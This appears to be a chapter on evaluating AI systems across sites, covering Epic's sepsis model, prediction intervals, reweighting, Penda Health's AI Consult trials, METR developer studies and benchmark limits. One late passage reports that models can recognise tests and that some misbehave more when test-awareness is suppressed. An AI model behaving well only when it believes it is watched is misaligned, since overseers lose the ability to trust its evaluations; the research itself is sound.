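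Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first.

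| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

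On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 had a higher AUROC at every site. But a fifth hospital could not predict its own results from any single row of the table.

### Who tested version 1, and where

In outside tests, version 1 averaged 0.11 below the bottom of Epic's range and 0.18 below the top. Possible explanations are that Epic tested its own product and that the model did worse in new hospitals.

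Location clearly matters. One study in the review by Patel and colleagues covered nine hospitals in one network, and the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. That spread is as large as the whole gap, and a change of tester can't explain it. But even the highest of the nine was below 0.76, so something other than location probably contributed too.

Much of the rest seems to come from how researchers counted a success. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored version 1 in three ways on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also dropped scores from after doctors had begun ordering tests or treatment for sepsis. The model used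 antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors' existing suspicion of an infection.

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, the senior author of the 2021 study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment. Choosing a different alert threshold couldn't have raised the AUROC, because it is calculated across all thresholds, but refitting the model to local patients might have.

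The closest thing to a test of location alone is a Colorado study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019). Its team included an Epic employee and used billing codes, as Epic had. They found an AUROC of 0.73 at five hospitals. This result suggests that moving to new hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10, roughly a quarter to a half of the gap, and that stricter definitions account for much of the remaining 0.08. The split is rough because the studies also covered different years and patients.

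None of these studies isolates the effect of having an independent tester. Outside tests don't always produce low numbers. The four-system study found an AUROC of 0.84 for version 1 at one site, and its results for version 2 mostly matched or exceeded Epic's. Testers probably influenced the results mainly by choosing the definition of the outcome. A cleaner design would have Epic's team and an outside team each apply both definitions at both sets of hospitals. Buyers can get most of the benefit by specifying the outcome and its timing before anyone compares sites.

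### What can differ between settings

The mix of cases is the easiest difference to overlook. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version 2 of the Epic sepsis model at nine Massachusetts hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.92 among emergency patients whom doctors sent home and 0.75 among those they admitted. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, but very ill patients look more alike. A hospital that counts every emergency visit will therefore report a better figure than one that counts only admissions, even if the model works equally well in both. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several conditions.

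Sites also differ in how common the condition is. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four systems, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Sites also record data differently. Version 2 can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals get those results faster than others. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before a usable score existed, which removed 30% of cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The score detected 60% of the remaining cases. If we count the excluded patients as missed, it detected about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

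Two datasets can use similar labels for different things. In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) tested whether an AI model of cell biology could predict the effects of switching off genes in two new experiments. The effect measure supplied with the new data measured something different from the one in the original data, so they rebuilt it before comparing results. The model had passed their test on new genes in the original experiment, but its predictions were negatively correlated with the results in both new experiments.

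Local practice can determine whether an AI system's advice is usable. IBM publicised up to 96% agreement on lung cancer treatment between its Watson for Oncology system and a panel of specialists. A Korean study of colon cancer found strict agreement in 48.9% of cases, and in only about 20% of patients aged 70 or over. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* attributes part of the difference to local treatment guidelines and insurers' reimbursement rules. However, the studies covered different cancers, and agreement in the Korean study rose to 65.8% when the researchers also counted treatments that Watson had listed only "for consideration".

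Even routine alert settings can affect how well a model performs. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals without local retraining. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them. They then simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce interruptions, and the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

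Large differences can exist within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95.1% of the clinical measurements at a single hospital had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Simple scoring rules lost accuracy where their component measurements were weaker predictors of sepsis, while machine learning models maintained their accuracy better.

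### Choosing the test sites

Evaluators often choose sites in different regions and of different types, as Wong and colleagues did with teaching, community and safety-net hospitals. This is sensible, but these categories may not capture the differences that affect performance. In Massachusetts, the AUROC hardly changed with the type of hospital (0.88 to 0.90), but the kind of patient made a large difference. Evaluators would do better to list the features likely to change the result and choose sites that differ on those.

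For the clinic assistant, these might be patients' ages, how many contacts are urgent, and who types the messages. Four sites are enough to vary all three:

| Site | Urgent patients who are older | Contacts that are urgent | Who usually types |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Few | Few | The patient |
| B | Few | Many | A relative or carer |
| C | Many | Few | A relative or carer |
| D | Many | Many | The patient |

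The table contains all four combinations of any two features. If the evaluator had used only sites where older patients relied on carers, nobody could tell whether age or the carers caused a poor result. The evaluator still can't measure each effect precisely with four sites, because clinics differ in many other ways. The evaluator would need eight sites to vary a fourth feature as evenly.

The evaluator or the buyers should choose the sites, because a vendor would be tempted to pick easy ones. None of the sites should have supplied data for developing the assistant, and at least one should be a place where the assistant seems likely to perform poorly. The report should give the result for each site, since the average can be good even if the assistant fails at one clinic.

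### A range for the next site

Suppose a hospital is considering version 1 and has the AUROCs from the nine-hospital study: 0.54, 0.56, 0.72, 0.69, 0.70, 0.69, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.72. It can calculate two quite different intervals from them:

1. The mean is 0.653, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread between hospitals, is 0.069.
2. For a 95% interval from nine values, the multiplier is 2.306. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because nine hospitals give only a rough idea of the spread.
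3. The confidence interval for the mean is 0.653 ± 2.306 × 0.069 ÷ √9, or about 0.60 to 0.71.
4. The prediction interval for one new hospital is 0.653 ± 2.306 × 0.069 × √(1 + 1/9), or about 0.49 to 0.82.

The first interval describes performance at the average hospital, which might interest a regulator or Epic. A single hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs the second. At that hospital, the model could be useless or could nearly match Epic's best figure. On the same assumptions, a new hospital would have about a one in four chance of an AUROC below 0.60 and about a one in eleven chance of reaching 0.76.

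The calculation assumes that hospital results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution and that the new hospital resembles the nine. Since all nine belonged to one network, the true range for a hospital outside it may be wider. Random error within each hospital hardly matters, because even the smallest contributed about 34,000 encounters.

Testing more patients at the same nine hospitals would therefore barely narrow either interval. Testing more hospitals would help, as the next table shows for the same spread of 0.069:

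| Sites tested | Interval for the mean | Interval for one new site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 0.17 | ± 0.34 |
| 5 | ± 0.09 | ± 0.21 |
| 9 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.17 |
| 20 | ± 0.03 | ± 0.15 |
| 100 | ± 0.01 | ± 0.14 |

Results from three sites, the number Epic used for each version, give very little information about performance at a fourth. Going from three sites to nine halves the interval for a new site, but going from 20 to 100 barely narrows it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between hospitals. For version 2, the four results in the study by Wong and colleagues give a lower limit of about 0.71 for a new hospital, which is much better than 0.49 but well below the reported 0.82 to 0.92.

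An average across studies can look precise even when results vary widely between them. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI systems for diagnosing lupus, an autoimmune disease. Average sensitivity was 91%, with a confidence interval from 86% to 94%. The prediction interval, which is the range expected for a new study, ran from 56% to 99%, so a new clinic could not rule out missing almost half its cases.

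### How often results hold elsewhere

Most developers never find out how their system performs at a new site. Only 9 of the 29 lupus studies included an independent external validation. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) found one in only 20 of 264 studies, even though the median reported accuracy was 95.3%. They could compare a system's internal and external results within the same study in ten cases, and performance was lower on the external data in eight. Ten comparisons are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that a buyer should expect some loss of performance.

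Some results do hold. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's figures for several prediction tools with those from outside studies:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside average | Range of outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | One study |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
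| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |

The tools for deterioration and death in intensive care performed almost exactly as Epic had reported. The readmission tool did slightly better than Epic's figure at one North Carolina hospital, but no better than chance among patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. A vendor's figure isn't always too optimistic, so a buyer who subtracted 0.10 from every AUROC would reject some good tools.

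But an accurate average doesn't guarantee a good result at each site. Applying the same calculation as before to the 15 patient groups in the deterioration studies gives a range of about 0.66 to 0.91 for a new group. The lowest result came from patients with COVID-19, who differ from ordinary ward patients. Actual results may also be somewhat worse than the published ones, since Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results.

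### Reweighting a result for different patients

An adopter can sometimes predict how a result will change. Suppose the clinic assistant misses 2% of urgent cases in younger patients and 10% in older ones. Its overall miss rate at any clinic is then:

miss rate = (younger share × 2%) + (older share × 10%)

If an assistant misses 10% of urgent cases in older patients and 2% in other patients, its overall miss rate depends on the mix of patients. At a clinic where 20% of urgent cases are in older patients, the rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. Where 60% are in older patients, the same assistant's rate is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%, nearly twice as high.

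The shares must be shares of urgent cases, because the miss rate is calculated only from those. In data from Tuttle and colleagues, the sepsis model at an alert score of 25 caught 35% of cases in patients under 34, 59% in those aged 34 to 69, and 67% in older patients. Weighting these by the number of sepsis cases in each group (54, 445 and 550) gives 62%, the overall sensitivity they reported. Weighting by hospitalizations would give 55%, because young people accounted for many hospitalizations but few sepsis cases. At a hospital where the three groups made up 20%, 50% and 30% of sepsis cases, the same formula would predict a sensitivity of about 57%.

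The nurses' miss rate needs reweighting too. The clinics' pass mark allows at most 1 percentage point more missed cases than the nurse line, and nurses may also find older patients harder to assess. If nurses miss 3% of urgent cases in younger patients and 8% in older ones, they miss 4% at the first clinic and 6% at the second. The assistant would then be 0.4 points better than the nurses at the first clinic and 0.8 points worse at the second. Comparing its 6.8% with the nurses' old rate of 4% would make that 0.8-point gap look like 2.8 points.

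A reweighted estimate is also less certain than the original. If the first trial had 8,070 urgent cases, only 1,614 would be in older patients. The original estimate of 3.6% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The margin for the reweighted estimate of 6.8% would be about 0.9 points, because it depends more heavily on that smaller group.

The bigger risk is that the formula's central assumption is wrong. It assumes that, within each age group, the assistant misses the same share of cases at both clinics. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which describes when researchers can apply a result from one population to another. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the two populations differ. Reweighting by age works if the clinics differ only in their patients' ages. If they also differ in something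 else that affects the chance of a missed case, reweighting works only if researchers can measure that factor and include it in the weights.

Suppose that at the second clinic relatives usually type for older patients and leave out symptoms. The assistant might then miss 15% of urgent cases in older patients instead of 10%. Its overall miss rate would be 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 15% = 9.8%, which is 3.8 points worse than the nurses' rate. The evaluator couldn't detect this from the first clinic's data if patients there typed for themselves. Adding "who types" to the weights would solve the problem only if the evaluator had tested enough cases of both kinds, so the four sites should differ in who types.

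Reweighting is still worth doing because it takes minutes and can rule out a bad purchase early. If the assistant looks unacceptable after an adjustment for age, the buyer can avoid paying for a local trial. A favourable estimate is weaker evidence, because it depends on an assumption that the buyer can check only with data from the new site.

### Alert scores do not carry over

In the four-system study, a cut-off score of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while a cut-off of 37 caught the same share at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cut-off, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Each health system had retrained the model on its own patients, so the same score meant different things at different sites.

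The same problem occurs without retraining. In the review by Patel and colleagues, a cutoff score of 45 on Epic's end-of-life tool identified 63% of the patients with metastatic cancer who died, but only 23% of those who died in the general population aged 65 and over. Its specificity was 70% in the first group and 98% in the second. At the vendor's default cutoff, the tool would therefore perform quite differently in a cancer clinic and a family practice.

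A short observation window can make a cut-off look even worse. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied version 1 in two public emergency departments in Houston that used Epic's recommended cut-off score of 6. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within six hours of an alert. Over the whole hospital stay it caught 41%, but about half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. An adopter comparing sites has to use the same window at each.

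The choice of cut-off also depends on how many alerts staff can handle. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, Michigan would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients to find 25 with sepsis, while MetroHealth would flag about 50 to find 11. A ward with one spare nurse might manage MetroHealth's workload but not Michigan's. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which used data from 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals, found that when staff have limited time, a model with a higher AUROC can do less good than one with a lower AUROC, even with the best cut-off for each.

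### When to test locally

Every site that uses a score to trigger action should set the cut-off with its own data. It should also test the system's accuracy locally if any of these apply:

- Someone has retrained the system on local data, so nobody else has tested that exact version.
- The prediction interval for a new site includes results that the buyer would refuse.
- The site's patients, records or working practices fall outside the range of the sites already tested.
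- The reweighted result is close to the pass mark, or there is a specific reason to think the system will behave differently within a group.

On this basis, nearly every hospital should test the sepsis model, because version 1 fails on the second point and retraining version 2 locally triggers the first. Retraining may be impractical for small hospitals. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, which would take a hospital with 8,000 a year more than four years to collect. Such a hospital could share data with similar hospitals or test the standard version, which did reasonably well on the patient-level measure in Boston.

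A site can skip local testing when several similar sites have tested the same configuration, their results indicate that failure is unlikely, and mistakes are easy to correct. A tool that drafts meeting notes might qualify, but the clinic assistant wouldn't, because a missed urgent case can kill someone.

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run a model silently first, with its scores hidden from staff. Dutta and colleagues did this for more than five months before their hospitals considered using the sepsis model. A silent run puts no patient at risk from bad alerts, and it prevents alerts from changing the treatment that researchers later use to decide who had sepsis. The clinics could do something similar by running the assistant on recorded messages while nurses continue to answer patients.

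A local test can be much smaller than the original trial if it targets the doubtful assumption. The second clinic would need about 440 urgent cases in older patients, instead of 8,070 per group, to distinguish a miss rate of 15% in those patients from the expected 10% at the same statistical error rates as the main trial. This test would probably detect the failure that reweighting can't, but it wouldn't prove that the assistant meets the pass mark.

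Some clinics have too few cases to do even that. At a miss rate of 4%, a clinic with 200 urgent cases a year would expect about eight misses, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 1.7% to 7.7%. Such a clinic could detect a very large increase in misses but not a difference of 1 or 2 percentage points. It should pool its cases with clinics that have similar patients and ways of working, and keep the nurse line as the default until they have enough cases between them.

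## Testing with real users and in live conditions

Moving a general-purpose model from a benchmark to a clinic is a bigger change than moving it between hospitals. Developers usually test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but patients give incomplete descriptions, misread the reply or ignore it. Suppose the clinic assistant wrongly says "wait" in 4% of urgent cases when given a complete written description. In real use, 15% of urgent patients might leave out an important symptom, and the assistant might tell 40% of those patients to wait. Its miss rate would then be 0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 40% = 9.4%. If 5% of the patients it correctly told to come in stayed at home anyway, about 14% of urgent patients would go without same-day care, while a benchmark would show only the 4% error rate.

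### A ladder of tests

The clinics can get from the benchmark to their patients in five steps. Each brings back something that the cheaper tests leave out.

| Test | What happens | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | The assistant answers written cases that clinicians have already judged | A fast, repeatable comparison of versions | Hours of computing, plus clinicians' time to write and mark cases |
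| Simulated users | Another model plays the patient | Follow-up questions and long conversations | Little more, plus checks that the simulated patients are realistic |
| Recruited users | People act out cases that the evaluator gives them | Real typing, misreading and impatience | Weeks, and payments to hundreds of people |
| Silent running | The assistant processes real contacts while nurses answer them, and nobody acts on its output | Real illnesses in their real proportions | Months, data links and privacy agreements |
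| Limited live use | Some patients get the assistant's replies | The effect of those replies on what patients do | Months, supervision and some risk to patients |

Simulated users are good for finding faults, because an evaluator can run thousands of conversations overnight, but they are less reliable for estimating how often faults will happen. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that scripted agents remove the variation in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and repurpose tools. They want large panels of recruited people to describe how they used or abandoned a system. Their white paper presents a testing forum that depends on sponsors and explains a method without reporting results, so it is more a reasonable argument than evidence. The clinics can check a simulator by running the same cases with recruited people. If the system misses 5% of 1,000 urgent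 conversations with simulated patients but 9% with recruited people, the clinics should use the simulator only to look for faults.

Recruited users matter a great deal when testing medical advice. Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a preregistered randomized study of language models as medical assistants for the general public. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discussed that study with related research and concluded that patients should not yet use public models for diagnosis or triage. Ranji points out that clinicians spend much of their day working out a diagnosis from incomplete information, whereas a tidy test case provides the missing information. The models in the Oxford study are old, so its results don't show how a current assistant would perform. To find out, clinics would need to recruit people to use the version they plan to buy.

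They could randomly assign recruits to the assistant or to a nurse, with 1,000 urgent cases in each group. If the assistant missed 9.4% and the nurses 4%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 8 percentage points. The clinics' limit is 1 point, so they could reject the assistant after a few weeks without exposing any sick patients to it. A good result would be less conclusive, because someone acting out chest pain isn't frightened or in pain and has probably just read a neat list of the symptoms.

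Silent running works much better for a tool that reads notes or scans than for one that talks with patients. A conversational assistant running silently can read what patients tell the nurse, but it can't ask its own questions. If the nurse's questions reveal the important symptom, the assistant benefits from the nurse's skill and looks better than it is. The clinics could reduce this problem by giving the assistant only the patient's opening message, but it still couldn't ask any questions.

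Limited live use is the only one of the five tests that measures what patients do with the advice. The clinics can reduce the risk by having a nurse re-read every "wait" reply within the hour and phone anyone who needs care. They might plan to pause after 500 urgent cases if the assistant has missed 32 or more. An assistant with a true miss rate of 4% would have less than a 1% chance of missing that many, and one with a true miss rate of 9.4% would have about a 1% chance of missing fewer than 32. If one contact in ten is urgent, it would take about 5,000 contacts to reach 500 urgent cases. If nurses had to re-read 4,500 replies at three minutes each, they would need 225 hours. The pause rule catches a bad failure early, but the clinics would still need the much larger trial to show that the assistant is within 1 point of the nurses.

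### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has taken a tool called AI Consult through most of these stages. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can open, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing. The clinician makes every decision. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

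*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases from an early version of its tool and found no unsafe advice. However, clinicians had to click a button to get the advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically and tested it extensively before launch, but the tests didn't reveal that replies came too slowly to be useful when many clinicians used it at once. The team discovered this only by sitting with clinicians at work, and then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

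Penda also ran the tool in "shadow mode" for clinicians who didn't have access, recording the alerts they would have seen. After a month, visits by clinicians with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often as visits by clinicians without it. The alerts were mostly sound, but clinicians with the tool weren't acting on them. Penda responded with coaching, local champions and figures comparing each clinician with their colleagues.

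The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each clinic. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do the rating, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 22%, about 70% larger than with the physicians' ratings.

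Patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. The blinding protects against crude bias, but the raters judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could raise the ratings more than it improved the care.

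A second team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), then tested the tool's effect on patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the design or analysis, so the trial was independent of the model's developer. Two members of the team held stock options in Penda, however, so it was not entirely independent of the clinics that built the tool.

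The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing who had used AI. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). But the groups had different mixes of clinics, and one clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

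The trial therefore left open whether AI Consult helps patients. It was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only advises. Under the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 36,000 patients and 400 clinicians. Adding patients without adding clinicians to the original 103 would help less, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths might need more than 100,000 patients. They also warn that finding no difference in rare harms does not establish that care is as safe with the tool as without it.

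Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, and experts judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often. Some of the benefit may have been lost because clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest, and the experts thought 72% of these decisions unjustified. This time Penda added no incentives to use the tool. Evaluating only the advice would have led to a prediction of far more change in patient care than occurred.

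### METR's trials with software developers

METR's trials of programmers show how hard a live test can become once people like the tool. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so a satisfaction survey would have suggested a speedup instead of a slowdown.

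METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than these estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

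Some developers refused to join METR's trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand, which can hide time that AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 20 hours out of 100, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to report how long each task took.

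An organisation that waits until its staff depend on a tool will have the same problem. It should start the comparison during the pilot, while people are still willing to work without the tool. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Each option has a drawback. Assigning by developer, for example, would stop people from holding back tasks but would make it harder to recruit anyone who relies on AI. Researchers also have to monitor the comparison group. Kelly and colleagues list unauthorised AI use in that group, and model updates partway through, among the main threats to such trials.

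METR also analysed 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with the coding tool Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on productivity gains. This is much cheaper than a trial, but a transcript doesn't show what the person would have done without AI. Asking staff to estimate their own gains is even less reliable. During METR's review of Anthropic, employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, Infobae reports, and METR considered the answers very weak evidence.

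### Code that passes the test and fails review

METR also compared a coding benchmark with the judgment of software maintainers, which it is supposed to stand in for. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and tests its fixes automatically. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They decided whether they would accept each fix into the project, without being told whether a human or an AI had written it.

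Expert judgments are noisy. When METR gave maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this correction, scores from maintainers were still about 24 percentage points lower than scores from the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

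The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. The tests seldom failed a fix that maintainers would have accepted. Maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found an acceptable fix for only one problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that AI could handle tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests, but tasks of only about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers.

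These results undermine the common assumption that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of a project's problems. They don't show that AI is incapable of writing acceptable code, because each model got one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a fix after review. The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and newer models may do better.

### Why benchmark scores mislead

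One reason is contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. If a model would normally get 70% right but has memorised a fifth of the questions, it will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for this by writing about 1,200 new problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Contamination is therefore worth testing for, but it may not explain every high score. The clinics can avoid most of the risk by testing on their own recorded calls, provided the vendor has never had them.

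Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: software can score the answers, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes are seldom penalised. The measure can still show that one model is better than another at tasks of this kind, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing of substance from it.

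In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to calculate that models reach 80% success on real work at task lengths of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR bases its times on a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. If that accounted for a full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates would still be three to four times as long.

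Real performance is improving quickly, though. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A company that knew only the average couldn't tell which of these jobs to hand over to agents.

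Tests can also be too easy to distinguish between strong models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR couldn't establish an upper limit because the model had solved some of its hardest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Short medical tests have the same problem. If one assistant gets 96% of 200 questions right and another gets 98%, the second has made half as many errors, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point worse to 5 points better. The test therefore can't show whether the error rate has really halved, which clinics need to know when a single error can kill.

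The hardest problem to fix is that models can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This matters most for tests of honesty and safety, where a model can behave well while it thinks someone is checking. Tests of knowledge, such as whether an assistant knows the signs of a stroke, are less affected because recognising a test doesn't give a model more knowledge.

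Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by copying the spelling mistakes, missing details and odd changes of subject in real messages. They can also compare test results with results from silent running on similar cases. If the assistant is noticeably more cautious on the test, the clinics should trust the silent run.

### Using samples of real traffic

An evaluator can also build the test from real conversations, by giving a new version a random sample of messages that people have already sent and having experts judge the replies. These messages are much harder to distinguish from ordinary use than messages written for a test. They also include problems that no test writer would think of, and they reflect how common each kind of problem is. The clinics could sample 2,000 messages from the nurse line each time the vendor proposed a change.

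The method works best for a single reply. If the new version asks a different question from the nurse's, the record won't contain the patient's answer. The evaluator can judge whether the question was sensible but not how the conversation would have ended. Past conversations also come only from people who used the old service. Someone who never phones because of a stammer might be willing to type to an assistant, but wouldn't appear in the sample.

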